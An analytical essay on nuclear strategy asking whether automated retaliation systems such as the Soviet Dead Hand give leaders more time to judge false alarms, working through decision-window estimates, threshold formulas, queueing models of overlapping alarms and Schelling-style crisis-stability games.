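# Can Automating a Response Give People More Time to Decide?

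## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

A contingent response is an action that people choose in advance for a person or machine to carry out if a stated event occurs. The event or signal that sets it off is the trigger. An automated response is a contingent response that a machine carries out in whole or in part, such as a sprinkler system turning on in a fire or software blocking a bank card after an odd payment.

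Responses are usually automated for speed, but automation can arguably also give people more time to decide. Leaders and operators sometimes act hastily because they fear they will lose the chance to act if they wait. If automation ensures that waiting won't prevent the response, they can use the time to find out whether the threat is real. The simplest form of this argument comes from nuclear strategy, where a leader who knows that retaliation will follow an attack in any case has less reason to order it on a doubtful warning.

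The economist Thomas Schelling (1960) made the underlying point in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* without discussing automation. He argued that accidents, such as the meteors and stray bombs that started wars in novels of the time, only prompt decisions: "Decisions cause war." If a country's weapons can survive a surprise attack, it can wait for better evidence when an alarm sounds. Otherwise, it has minutes to choose between risking a war by mistake and risking the loss of its means of reply. Strategists call the safer position a secure second strike, meaning forces and communications that can retaliate after the worst attack an enemy could make.

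Communications matter as much as weapons, because surviving missiles are useless if nobody is left who can order their launch. Automation might fill this gap. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system for this purpose, known as Perimeter or "Dead Hand". According to *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), the system looked for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil, checked whether the link to the leadership still worked, and if it did not, passed the authority to launch to an officer in a bunker. The system was semi-automatic, meaning that machines carried out some of the steps but a person still had to carry out at least one.

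Even if such a system works perfectly, it addresses only one reason to act quickly. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that the US Congress required, lists three reasons why a president might want to use nuclear weapons quickly. One is to use them before an attack destroys them or cuts off command. The others are to restore deterrence after an enemy has already used a nuclear weapon, and to destroy enemy weapons before the enemy can fire them. A president who hopes to destroy missiles in their silos must act before the enemy launches them, and a promise of later retaliation does not give the president more time to do so.

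### The decision window

The decision window is the time between a usable warning and the last moment at which a given action is still possible. For nuclear missiles, the flight time sets the outer limit. A missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) reports that American planners allowed at least five of those minutes for the launch sequence, which left at most about 25 for everything else.

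Several steps must be completed within those 25 minutes before the president can decide. According to *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026), satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines within minutes of liftoff, and ground radars then track the missiles in mid-flight. Operators assess the data. Officers convene a conference, find the president, confirm the president's identity, and describe the attack and the possible replies.

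Estimates of how much time remains for that last step differ widely. The Congressional Research Service reports that some analysts put it at less than ten minutes. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation, estimates twelve minutes at most, and the nonproliferation scholar Jeffrey Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates two or three at best. Part of the disagreement is over how much time to subtract for the launch. The Nuclear Threat Initiative counts two minutes to launch a land-based missile, while Falcone and colleagues count at least five. According to a declassified 1975 report published by the National Security Archive (2019), American missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision.

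Submarines can fire from much closer to the coast, so their missiles may arrive in 15 minutes instead of 30. The launch sequence would take five of those minutes, leaving ten for detection, assessment, communication and decision. On all three estimates above, the steps other than the president's decision take at least 18 minutes in the long-range case. If they took as long for a submarine's missile, it would land before they were finished, and the president would have no time to decide.

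This arithmetic applies only to launch on warning, which means firing land-based missiles after sensors report an attack and before the first warhead lands. "Launch under attack" often means the same thing, and the American Joint Chiefs of Staff defined the two identically during the Cold War. The alternative is ride-out, which means absorbing the attack and deciding on retaliation afterwards. A submarine on patrol has no thirty-minute deadline, because the enemy does not know where it is. Bombers can leave their bases on warning and turn back later. Missiles in silos can't hide or be recalled after launch, so the pressure comes mainly from them. Chambers and colleagues think the pressure would be high only if an enemy launched a massive strike that looked likely to succeed, which they call the least likely and most dangerous of their cases.

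Better sensors therefore cannot lengthen the window much. The same authors point out that even perfect detection would add only seconds or minutes, because the missile's flight time does not change. They see four ways to relieve the pressure: create more time, use the available time better, reduce the need to decide within it, or give up the option of deciding so fast. A guaranteed response reduces the need to decide within the half hour, because less is lost when it runs out, but it does not add any time.

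### Two errors and one threshold

A false alarm is a warning of an attack that is not happening. The opposite error is a missed attack, a real one that the defender fails to recognise or answer in time. In *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision*, James Winnefeld (2019) sorts the possible outcomes by whether the reported attack is real and whether the president orders an immediate launch. Winnefeld is a retired admiral who once commanded NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attack.

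| | President launches at once | President does not launch |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack is real** | Retaliation, as planned | Missed attack: the chance to reply may be gone |
| **Attack is not real** | Nuclear war begun on a false alarm | A close call |

American nuclear doctrine requires that the forces always be able to carry out a president's order, and that they never launch without one or by accident. Cortino and Murphy call this the "always/never" requirement. Meeting one half makes the other harder to meet, and a simple warning system with invented numbers shows why.

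Suppose sensors score every suspicious event from 0 to 100, and operators raise the alarm when a score is above some threshold. With the threshold at 60, they might miss 20 of every 100 real attacks and raise a false alarm over one of every 100 harmless events. If they lower it to 40, they might miss only five attacks but raise five false alarms. No threshold eliminates both errors. Better evidence can reduce both, but it takes time to arrive. The American system requires confirmation from two kinds of sensor, such as satellite and radar, and the radar cannot detect a missile until it has been in flight for a while.

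The case for a guaranteed response depends on the top right cell of the table. If retaliation will come anyway, the president can wait to launch without losing the chance to retaliate. The president can then demand stronger evidence before acting, and more false alarms end as close calls.

Winnefeld's own proposal, "decide under attack", is meant to get this result without a machine. A president who doubted a warning could order a strike with a delay of a few hours. If the warning proved false, the president would cancel the strike, and if the president died in a real attack, it would go ahead. Winnefeld admits one remaining danger, that the president or the whole command system could be lost after a false warning had led to a delayed order and before anyone could cancel it, but considers the chance of this coincidence minuscule. That is fair for independent accidents but less so for sabotage,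 because one adversary could cause several of the failures together. Falcone and colleagues, who support the proposal, acknowledge a possible weakness in that an enemy might fake an attack convincingly on several systems and then cut communications. They answer that the delay and the alternative channels would still give people a chance to stop the strike.

An automated system carries a similar danger in the bottom right cell. Its trigger also has a threshold, and if something other than an attack crosses it, war can begin even though the president waited. RAND, an American research organisation, includes a false attack warning from Dead Hand among its scenarios for a mistaken Russian launch.

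### What automation does, and who gains the time

People use the word "automation" for at least three different jobs, and they do not all buy time.

An alarm clock guarantees a later response. Someone who wakes in the dark, unsure whether it is time to get up, can go back to sleep because the clock will ring at seven regardless.

A circuit breaker cuts the current in a fraction of a second, which contains the harm and gives the householder time to look for the fault. If it trips by mistake, the kitchen goes dark and someone has to walk to the fuse box. The action is reversible, which means that people can stop or undo it with tolerable harm once they find an error. Containment in cyber defence likewise limits harm by cutting off an affected machine, account or network so that an intrusion cannot spread. In a counterattack, defenders act on the attacker's systems, or on systems the attacker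 appears to use, and may damage a bystander's computers before anyone has checked whose they are.

Automation can also carry out the harmful act itself, faster than a person would. If two online shops use software that undercuts any rival's price within seconds, and one owner mistypes a price, both shops could be selling at a loss before either owner has looked at a screen. Without the software, someone might have had time to notice the error. A machine that fired missiles on a radar signal would be like this software, even if its builders thought of it as a guarantee. One that waited for nuclear explosions and a dead telephone line would be closer to the alarm clock.

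Any time that automation saves may go to someone other than the leader. Falcone and colleagues tell a fictional story about a sergeant at a warning station who has less than two minutes to assess and report an alarm. After the president adopts decide under attack, the sergeant can send the report and keep checking it, knowing that a correction will still arrive in time. The extra time matters because operators are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, and two minutes leaves little time to question that output. More time removes one excuse for not checking, but it does not ensure that operators will check or that the system will let them see the raw data.

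The rival may gain time as well. Schelling argued that if each side knows the other can safely wait, each has less reason to fear a sudden attack and less reason to strike first. Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side gains by striking first. But a system can reassure a rival only if the rival knows about it, and what the rival learns may frighten it instead. Schwartz and Horowitz study automation as a form of commitment, which means giving up the freedom to back down so that others believe a threat. A government could use such a threat to protect itself, or to keep others from helping a country it has just invaded. In the second case, the government gains leverage, and its opponents have to make their decisions under the threat of an automated response.

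That can lead to escalation, a move to a more violent or wider stage of a conflict. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, distinguish two unintended kinds. Accidental escalation occurs when a malfunction or loss of control causes a state to do something it never meant to do. Inadvertent escalation occurs when a state acts on purpose without realizing that the other side considers the act an escalation. Automation can contribute to both. Horowitz et al. also expect risky automation to appeal most to the governments that most fear losing their ability to retaliate. Those governments have the most to gain from a guarantee, but they are also likely to be the most nervous in a crisis.

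### The kinds of evidence

Formal models of decisions and crises show exactly which assumptions the claim needs. For example, a model can establish how likely an attack must be before waiting becomes the worse choice, given the harm each error would cause. But it assumes that a frightened president would reason that way.

The Cold War record shows what governments built and why they said they built it. According to Chambers and colleagues, officials correctly identified every past false missile warning before it reached the stage of a presidential decision on using nuclear weapons. That is reassuring about the warning systems, but it means the record has no case of a president deciding under time pressure how to respond to a false alarm. Much of the other evidence is secret or rests on judgement. Chambers and colleagues drew on 33 interviews, a workshop and two table-top exercises for their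 own study, and they concede that many of its conclusions are subjective.

History offers little data on automated nuclear threats, so Schwartz and Horowitz used experiments to fill some of the gap. In such experiments, researchers give randomly chosen groups the same hypothetical crisis with one detail changed, such as whether a person or a machine controls the launch, so that they can attribute a difference in the answers to that detail. The participants know that their choices won't kill anyone.

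Automatic systems in daily use, from reactor shutdowns to cyber defence, by contrast, act often enough for engineers to count their errors, and the consequences are real. But most of them take actions that people can reverse. A stock exchange can reopen after a mistaken halt, whereas nobody can recall a ballistic missile, so a good record in one field is only partial evidence for the other.

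## One leader facing an uncertain warning: what models say about waiting

A president warned of incoming missiles can launch at once or wait for better evidence. How sure should the president be before launching? To simplify the question, this section leaves out the rival, who may be alarmed by whatever the president does.

Let p be the chance that the attack is real, and s the chance that the ability to retaliate survives a wait. C is the loss from launching on a false alarm, and V is the loss from failing to retaliate against a real attack. Launching at once is a mistake only if the alarm is false, so its expected loss is (1 − p)C. Waiting is a mistake only if the attack is real and the means of retaliation don't survive it, so its expected loss is p(1 − s)V. Launching at once is therefore better only if

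p > C / (C + (1 − s)V)

Suppose the two losses are equal. If waiting is certain to destroy the means of retaliation (s = 0), the threshold is 0.5, so the president should launch if an attack is more likely than not. The threshold rises to 0.91 when s = 0.9 and to 0.99 when s = 0.99.

Many people would not weigh the losses equally. A leader who thinks that starting a nuclear war by mistake is ten times worse than leaving an attack unanswered has a threshold of 0.91 even at s = 0. For a leader with the opposite view, the threshold is 0.09 at s = 0, 0.5 at s = 0.9 and 0.91 at s = 0.99. A guarantee of later retaliation matters more to the second leader, who would otherwise launch at a roughly 10% probability of attack. Once the missiles are in the air, deterrence has already failed, so a leader might then privately put V quite low, while needing the enemy to believe that it is high.

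The formula accounts only for the fear of losing the means of reply. By waiting, the president may also lose a chance to destroy the enemy's remaining missiles in their silos. If that loss is D, the threshold becomes C / (C + (1 − s)V + D). When D is as large as C, the threshold can't rise above 0.5, even with a perfect guarantee.

The chance p also differs from the reliability of the sensors, because it depends on how likely an attack was before they detected anything. In an invented example, a pattern of signals is a thousand times more likely during an attack than without one. On a quiet day, when the odds against an attack are a million to one, the signals reduce those odds to a thousand to one, and p is 0.1%. In a crisis, when the odds against an attack start at a thousand to one, the same signals raise p to 50%. A leader with s = 0 and equal losses is then at the threshold for launching,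 while one with s = 0.9 should still wait.

American procedure once included a rough version of this reasoning. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair, who wrote that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence. Positive indications from any two were enough for a high-confidence report. In a bad enough crisis, intelligence already provided one of them, so a fault in a single sensor could be enough to produce a high-confidence report.

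### A device that can itself be wrong

Now give the president a machine that will retaliate if the attack proves real. It raises s, so the president can afford to wait, but it may also fire by mistake. Let h be the chance that the leader launches on a false alarm without the device, and h′ the chance with it. Let f be the chance that the device fires on a false alarm that the leader has rightly let pass. The total chance of an accidental launch with the device is h′ + (1 − h′)f, which is lower than h only if

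f < (h − h′) / (1 − h′)

Suppose h is 2% and the device reduces it to 0.5%. The device then lowers the total chance of an accidental launch only if f is below about 1.5%. If f is 1%, the total falls from 2% to about 1.5%, but if f is 3%, it rises to about 3.5%, even though the leader is only a quarter as likely to launch by mistake.

A device might also fire when no alarm has reached the leader, as could happen in RAND's Dead Hand scenario. Assume that a serious false alarm reaches the leader once in ten years and that the device never fires on one. With the same h and h′, the device prevents about one accidental launch every 670 years (0.0015 a year). If it misfires on its own more often than that, it causes more accidental launches than it prevents. Engineers would need about 2,000 years of faultless operation to show with 95% confidence that it misfires less often than that, so they would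 have to rely on analysing the parts.

### Raising s without a machine

A harder silo or another submarine on patrol also raises s, without adding a trigger that could fire on a false signal. The better a country's forces can survive, the less a device can add to s. The table shows the effect of a hypothetical device that rescues retaliation in nine of every ten cases where it would otherwise fail, with C equal to V.

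| s without the device | Threshold without it | s with the device | Threshold with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 0.99 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

In the last row, few false alarms would be convincing enough to fall between the two thresholds. A leader who follows the formula would hardly ever launch by mistake, so h is already close to zero. If h were 0.1%, even a device that made the leader perfectly patient would do harm unless f were below 0.1%.

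Some analysts put the United States near the bottom of this table. Falcone and colleagues cite simulations from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which hundreds of American silo missiles would probably survive a first strike. War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack* makes a similar case from published data on missile accuracy and silo hardness. It concludes that the United States might even have more weapons per target after an attack than before it. This is because, as Falcone and colleagues explain, many Russian silos would by then be empty and no longer worth hitting. If that is right, launching early adds no deterrence.

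But s depends on whether the order gets through as well as on whether the weapons survive. If the chance that enough weapons survive is 0.99 and the chance that someone with authority can still reach them is 0.6, s is only about 0.59 and the threshold is about 0.71. More missiles would hardly change either figure. A device makes most sense for a country whose weapons would survive an attack but whose leaders might not. Sturdier communications would also raise s, without giving a machine the power to launch. Winnefeld's delayed order would raise s too. Its counterpart to f is the chance that the president's cancellation doesn't arrive.

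### Alarms that outlast the deadline

The threshold formula treats waiting as a single step that reveals the truth. In practice, operators need time to resolve an alarm and may not finish before the decision window closes. In 1984, the mathematician Linn Sennott and the computer scientist Brian Crissey studied this problem with a computer simulation and a model from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, describes their central assumption that war follows if operators have not resolved a false alarm by the "use them or lose them" point, the last moment when threatened missiles can still be launched. They treat retaliation at that point as automatic, whatever the value of p.

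The risk from each alarm then depends on whether operators can resolve it within the time available, w. If resolution times follow an exponential distribution with mean m, the share of alarms still unresolved after w minutes is e^(−w/m). With an illustrative mean of 3 minutes, 1.8% of alarms are unresolved after 12 minutes and 0.03% after 24, so doubling the window reduces the risk more than fiftyfold.

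That is a very large benefit from 12 minutes, and it depends on the exponential distribution. Barrett and colleagues, who use this distribution, trace it to a 1986 paper by Sennott, Crissey and a co-author and warn that it is based more on mathematical reasoning than on data. Under an exponential distribution, an alarm that has gone unresolved for ten minutes is as likely to be settled in the next minute as one that has just begun, but real alarms that last that long are probably the harder ones to resolve.

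Suppose, in a second invented example, that 99% of alarms take an average of 2.7 minutes to resolve and the remaining 1% take an average of 30 minutes, with each group following its own exponential distribution. The overall average is still about 3 minutes, and 1.8% of alarms are still unresolved after 12 minutes. But after 24 minutes about 0.5% are unresolved, roughly fourteen times the share in the first example. A few extra minutes help little with the slow alarms. For those, the leader needs to be able to wait past the deadline, which a guaranteed response or a survivable force is meant to allow.

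In their 1986 paper *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott put the idea into a model of the whole warning and launch sequence. They found that leaders would have almost no time to decide unless their country was ready to launch on the first warning, and they saw evidence that both superpowers expected to adopt such a policy in a serious crisis. Under such a policy, a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of all lengthy crises. This is an estimate of how often such alarms would occur, and it is a forecast of war only if leaders always launch in response.

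Barrett and colleagues took their decision times from that paper. They took the average time to resolve an alarm, most likely 3.5 minutes, from the same group's work. With their most likely values for a crisis, about 0.3% of American alarms and about 1% of Russian alarms over land-based missiles would last longer than the time available. For alarms over missiles from a nearby submarine, the American figure would be about 40%, and the Russian figure would be 100% because the Russian leader would have no time to decide.

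In their model, keeping submarines far from the other side's coast lowers the chance of a mistaken launch. If both countries did so and each believed the other, the median estimate of that yearly chance would fall from 0.9% to 0.3%. If only one did, it would fall to 0.5%. The model was bound to show a fall, because extra minutes always help under the exponential formula, so this result isn't separate evidence that leaders would use the minutes well.

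Sennott (1988), in *Overlapping False Alarms*, examined a different danger, that a second false alarm might arrive before operators had cleared the first and seem to confirm it. The model treats alarms like customers at a shop with one clerk, and an overlap occurs when a customer has to queue. The average resolution time of 3.5 minutes is a guess, halfway between a reported minimum of one minute and one alarm known to have lasted six. With 144 alarms a year, two would overlap about once in seven years. Doubling the number of alarms makes overlaps four times as frequent, because twice as many alarms can each be interrupted by twice as many others. At these rates the result depends almost entirely on the average resolution time, so the doubts about the exponential distribution matter much less here.

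Sennott also applied the model to the rule that a satellite and a radar must both report an attack. The rule fails if a radar false alarm arrives while operators are still working on a satellite false alarm. If each system produced a hundred false alarms a year, this would happen about once in fifteen years.

### Marsh's model of the warning system

Marsh, a US Navy lieutenant, thought such models left out most of what happens at NORAD. Marsh's thesis follows a warning minute by minute, starting with a missile that takes 30 minutes to arrive. Satellites need about two minutes to detect and report the launch, and the system takes another half minute to classify it as a threat. A second kind of sensor picks up the missile three to seven minutes later, and NORAD's commander needs half a minute to assess the result. Carrying out a launch order takes at least three minutes, though Marsh considers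 six more realistic because of the shock and confusion of receiving a real order.

This leaves the president 14 to 21 minutes. That is more than the two to twelve minutes estimated earlier, partly because Marsh allows only about a minute for each conference before the decision and lets the conferences overlap with the radar's work. If a submarine launches a missile with a 12-minute flight time, the president has at most three minutes and may have none.

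Unlike the Joint Chiefs, Marsh distinguishes launch on warning from launch under attack. Under launch on warning, the president may fire after one type of sensor has reported an attack and the sensor site has confirmed it. Launch under attack requires reports from two types of sensor and a predicted impact on friendly territory. NORAD would report low confidence in the first case and high confidence in the second.

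To compare the policies, Marsh assumed one serious false alarm a year, based on six in the early warning records. Under launch on warning, each could lead to war, so the expected wait for an accidental nuclear war is at least one year. Under launch under attack, two independent false alarms would have to overlap for the three minutes needed to launch, so the second must begin within 27 minutes of the first. The chance of that is 27 minutes divided by the minutes in a year, or about 0.000051, so the expected wait is at least 19,467 years. Marsh concluded that the United States would probably never launch by accident under this policy.

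Both numbers are less reliable than they look. In all six recorded cases, the sensor site told NORAD that it had detected nothing, so none would have met Marsh's definition of launch on warning. The longer estimate depends on the two false alarms being independent. Marsh left sabotage out of the model but acknowledged that it would shorten the wait. Sennott also assumed independence and pointed out that overlaps become more likely if false alarms tend to cluster.

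In Marsh's calculation for submarine missiles, a second false alarm has only nine minutes in which to begin, so the expected wait is longer, about 58,400 years. By this measure, the president is safest when there is the least time to think. The calculation covers only the chance that two sensors fail together, not the pressure on the person who has to interpret them.

Most of the gap between Marsh's and Sennott's estimates comes from which alarms they counted. Sennott counted every conference that NORAD called to evaluate a possible threat, while Marsh counted only those that led to the next, more senior conference. The frequency of double alarms rises with the square of the number of alarms, so having 144 alarms a year instead of one makes double alarms about 20,000 times as frequent. Marsh's formula gives a double alarm about once a year with Sennott's count, and Sennott's formula gives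 one about every 150,000 years with Marsh's count.

Marsh has the better argument on this point, since operators settled most of those conferences as routine and few looked like an attack. Marsh attributes the growing number of conferences to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new criteria for calling one. But Sennott worried that the frequent, minor alarms might be the most dangerous, because they are the ones likely to coincide. Neither model shows whether operators would mistake two minor alarms for one serious attack.

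Marsh also objected to the automatic retaliation in Sennott and Crissey's models, and to an earlier model by Bernard Bereanu. In Bereanu's model, an alarm in one country's warning system set off its missiles, which triggered the other country's warning system and then that country's missiles. The American computers that reported attacks were entirely separate from those that controlled launches, and people judged the data at every step. Marsh added that waiting can show whether an alarm is real. If the system predicts an impact in 10 minutes and the officers are still conferring after 15, there was probably no missile. A leader who can let the deadline pass without launching gets this evidence just by waiting, whereas in Sennott and Crissey's models the war has already begun by then.

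### When an analyst should raise the alert

The leader can use this time only if someone raises the alarm early enough, and that person also has to choose between acting and waiting. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2016) models this choice for an intelligence analyst who sees signs that an adversary may be preparing an attack. The analyst uses each new signal to update the probability that the adversary's plan is at each possible stage. From these probabilities, the analyst estimates how soon an attack could come and compares the loss from alerting the leader now with the expected loss from waiting for another signal. If waiting looks better, the analyst repeats the process in the next period.

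In the model, each planned response needs a certain lead time, and an alert that leaves less counts as a failure even if it is correct. A guarantee of retaliation reduces the lead time that retaliation needs, but moving bombers or sheltering civilians takes as long as before. An analyst who relied on the guarantee and held back a doubtful warning could leave the leader too little time for those other options.

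Alerts also do much less harm than launches, and leaders can usually call them off, so the threshold for raising one should be far lower. If a missed attack does 100 times as much harm as a false alert, and a late alert is useless, the formula at the start of this section gives a threshold of about 1%. A 2% suspicion of an attack can thus justify an alert but fall far short of justifying a launch.

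Blum and Paté-Cornell apply their model to the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. The Japanese fleet's radio silence was informative, but American analysts misread it. Blum and Paté-Cornell, who knew in hindsight which silence mattered, think this kind of reasoning might have given leaders valuable information because the possible harm was so great, even though any particular attack was fairly unlikely.

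Current American doctrine also accepts possible false warnings to gain time to alert forces in a region. The Nautilus Institute (2026) describes this doctrine of "assured" warning in its summary of a US Strategic Command instruction released under the Freedom of Information Act. The tradeoff is reasonable if an alert sends people to shelters, but less so if the alert also starts a clock for launching missiles.

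Blum and Paté-Cornell assume that the analyst and the leader have the same preferences. An analyst who expects to be blamed for a missed attack but forgiven for a false alert would raise the alarm sooner than the leader might want, and the leader might learn to discount the analyst's warnings.

### How the leader behaves

The largest gap in all these models is how the leader would decide. Barrett and colleagues estimated the chance that a leader who received a false warning would launch, rather than assuming that a leader always would. For calm periods they had a single case, from 1995, when a Norwegian research rocket set off a Russian alert and Russia did not launch. Their method turns that case into an average launch probability of one in three. For a crisis they had no cases, so they treated every probability from 0 to 100% as equally likely, which averages 50%.

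These figures reflect how little is known, but they strongly affect the results. Barrett and colleagues' average estimate for the yearly chance of a mistaken launch is 2%, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 7%. History can't narrow that range much, because by their own statistical test, 37 years without a war from such a launch rule out only average estimates above about 8% a year.

The same uncertainty affects the case for a device. In the earlier example, h was 2%, the device removed three-quarters of it, and f had to be below 1.5%. If h is one in three and the device again removes three-quarters, f can be as high as 27%. The same device might therefore add to the risk under a steady leader but reduce it under a rash one, and nobody has measured which kind of leader a country has.

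The models also don't explain why h′ should be lower than h. The threshold formula shows that a leader with a guarantee should wait for better evidence, but only if the leader believes in the guarantee. A president who doubts that the machine will work has no reason to wait longer, so h′ equals h and any chance of a misfire adds risk with no benefit.

Marsh thought it impossible to predict how politicians would respond to an actual attack, and suspected that they might hesitate. After decades of peace, a president might be unwilling to launch immediately even on good evidence. In that case h is already small, so a device could do little to reduce haste and would mainly retaliate on behalf of a leader who had waited too long.

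## Two rivals who fear each other: when an automatic response calms or provokes

A leader deciding whether to wait also has to guess what the rival will do in the meantime, and the rival faces the same problem. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, compared them to a householder and a burglar, both armed, who meet downstairs at night. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly. But each may think that the other is about to shoot, or that the other expects to be shot, and either might fire in self-defence.

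Schelling first raised the problem in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), a paper for RAND. He asked whether two rational sides could increase each other's fear until they fought a war that neither wanted.

### Schelling's model

This table shows Schelling's example. The first number in each cell is the outcome's value to the country, and the second is its value to the rival.

| | Rival attacks | Rival holds back |
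|---|---|---|
| **Country attacks** | 0, 0 | 0.5, −0.5 |
| **Country holds back** | −0.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 |

Peace is best for both, so neither has a reason to attack unless it fears the other. Let q be the chance that a country's rival attacks anyway, because it is irrational, it secretly prefers war, or someone launches by mistake. Holding back is worth (1 − q) − 0.5q to the country, and attacking is worth 0.5(1 − q). The two are equal when q is 0.5, so striking first is better only if the rival seems more likely than not to attack.

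More generally, if a successful surprise is worth h to the attacker and −h to the victim, striking first is better than waiting only if q is above 1 − h. The threshold is 90% when h is 0.1 and 10% when h is 0.9. This is the threshold from the previous section in another form, where the loss from attacking wrongly is 1 − h and the loss from waiting wrongly is h.

Schelling found that fear does not build on itself in this model. Suppose each side has a 20% chance of attacking by mistake, and both know it. That is below the threshold of 50%, so neither attacks on purpose. Each knows that the other has reasoned the same way, so neither has anything more to fear than an accident. The risk of accidents lowers the value of holding back from 1 to 0.64, but holding back is still the better choice. If one side's chance of attacking by mistake rises above 50%, the other attacks to forestall it, and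 the first side, expecting this, attacks too.

But fear can build when each side becomes gradually more likely to attack as it feels more threatened. A nervous householder might be a little more likely to shoot each time the burglar twitches. Schelling saw the same pattern in warning systems. A government that thinks an attack has become more likely will accept weaker evidence of one, and so is more likely to "retaliate" against a false alarm. This makes it more dangerous to its rival, which then has reason to accept weaker evidence too.

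Whether this process settles depends on how strongly each side reacts. Suppose a crisis adds one percentage point to each side's chance of attacking by mistake, and each side then adds half a point for every point the other adds. Each ends up two points higher. If they add 0.9 of a point instead, each ends up ten points higher. If they match each other point for point, the process never settles.

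Both sides end up with more sensitive warning systems than they would if they chose jointly. In the symmetrical version of the model, they would even be better off agreeing to have no warning systems, as long as a successful surprise attack is worth less than peace. But such agreements are hard to enforce, because neither side can see how much evidence the other will demand in an emergency.

An automatic response can weaken or strengthen this process. A guarantee of retaliation lets a government keep demanding good evidence when its rival becomes nervous. A machine that fires on warning strengthens the process if its owners set it to accept weaker evidence in a crisis.

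### When a first-strike advantage is not enough to cause war

In Schelling's table, a side that expects war does better by striking first. Powell (1989), in *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, showed that a crisis can be stable despite such an advantage. Powell studied games in which neither side ever uses the advantage, and identified four general conditions that together guarantee this stability. Powell concluded that stability depends on how several factors interact, and that strategists had focused too narrowly on first-strike advantages.

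Adding a third choice to Schelling's table shows how this can happen. Suppose the leader can also give in, which reliably ends the danger and is worth 0.6. A first strike is never worth more than 0.5, so giving in is always better than striking, however likely an attack seems. The leader holds back while q is below about 27% and gives in above that. The first-strike advantage is as large as before but no longer leads to war.

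The result depends on how bad it is to give in. If giving in is worth only 0.2, the leader's best choice is still to strike first when q is between 50% and 60%.

Powell's result also has limits. *International Relations Applications of Game Theory*, a survey of such models, describes Powell's game as one of complete information, meaning that each side knows what the other wants, which leaders in a real crisis often don't. In *Crisis stability games*, Bracken and Shubik (1993) solved two enriched versions of an escalation model and found that the solution could switch from holding back to striking first, depending on the game's structure and the values of the outcomes.

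Automation can affect whether a leader can still give in. A device that retaliates only after a nuclear attack leaves both leaders free to compromise. But if a device will fire unless the rival withdraws by a deadline, and its owner can't stop it, only the rival can prevent the attack.

### How a guarantee calms both sides

Suppose country A builds a device that makes its retaliation almost certain. In Schelling's table, A then loses 0.1 instead of 0.5 if country B catches it waiting, because A no longer has to launch in time. For B, a successful surprise attack on A is worth 0.1 instead of 0.5, because retaliation will follow.

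A should now strike first only if it thinks an attack is at least 83% likely, up from 50%. B's threshold rises to 64%, even though B has built nothing. A also knows that B has less to gain from a surprise attack, so it has reason to doubt a warning of one. B has less reason to fear that A will act on a false alarm. Each side can therefore wait longer for evidence.

B is still more nervous than A, because A could gain 0.5 by surprising B. If B builds the same device, both thresholds rise to 90%. Schelling used the same reasoning to argue that, if nobody could find missile submarines, the United States should perhaps not even want to be the only country that had them, because a rival confident in its own forces has less reason to strike first.

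Larger arsenals can have the same effect without a machine. In one of Schelling's examples, an attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one of the defender's missiles, and the defender needs 100 survivors to retaliate. To prevent retaliation, the attacker needs just over 200 missiles if the defender has 200, more than 800 if the defender has 400, and more than 2,400 if the defender has 800. When both sides have many missiles, neither could easily build or hide enough extra ones to make a first strike safe.

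### Knowledge, belief and secrecy

A secret device can still help A's leader wait, because the leader knows about it. But it doesn't calm B, whose threshold stays at 50%. Schelling thought a government with no plan to attack should make sure its rival can see this, even while keeping other military secrets.

Game theorists have reached different conclusions about keeping the size of arsenals secret, according to the survey. Secrecy does harm in Barry Nalebuff's model, while in Joel Sobel's, two aggressive governments would both gain from secrecy but can't maintain it. The strongest governments reveal their strength to avoid being underestimated, which gives the next strongest the same reason to reveal theirs, and so on down. If the same logic applies to automatic retaliation, a government with a reliable system will want to show it, and a rival may take silence as a sign of weakness.

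But such a system is harder to show a rival than missiles are. A rival can count silos from a satellite but cannot see what evidence would trigger a computer. If B thinks there is only a 50% chance that A's device works, B's threshold rises to 58% instead of 64%. A could convince B by revealing more, but that might also reveal how to disable the device.

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, warn that an enemy planning a first strike might first hack an automated nuclear system to prevent retaliation. If B believes it has found a way to do this, surprise is worth 0.5 to B again, and B has a reason to strike before A repairs the fault. Meanwhile, A's leader may keep waiting, relying on a guarantee that no longer exists. Hackers from a third country could also use the system to start a war between that country's enemies.

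### The same device as a threat

A government that can guarantee retaliation may be tempted to threaten it over something less than national survival. Schwartz and Horowitz compare such a contest to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Suppose the winner gets 1, the loser gets −1, each gets 0 if both swerve, and each gets −100 if they crash. Driving straight is the better choice only if the chance that the other driver will do the same is below 1%. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, the other can be almost certain that the first will drive straight. The other driver should then swerve, but can't if they have thrown out their own steering wheel too.

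A leader who threatens nuclear war over a small piece of territory is hard to believe, because carrying it out would risk ruin. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that an automated threat is more believable, because a computer doesn't take that risk into account unless someone has programmed it to. They illustrate the idea with a Russian invasion of Estonia, and used the same scenario to test it in surveys.

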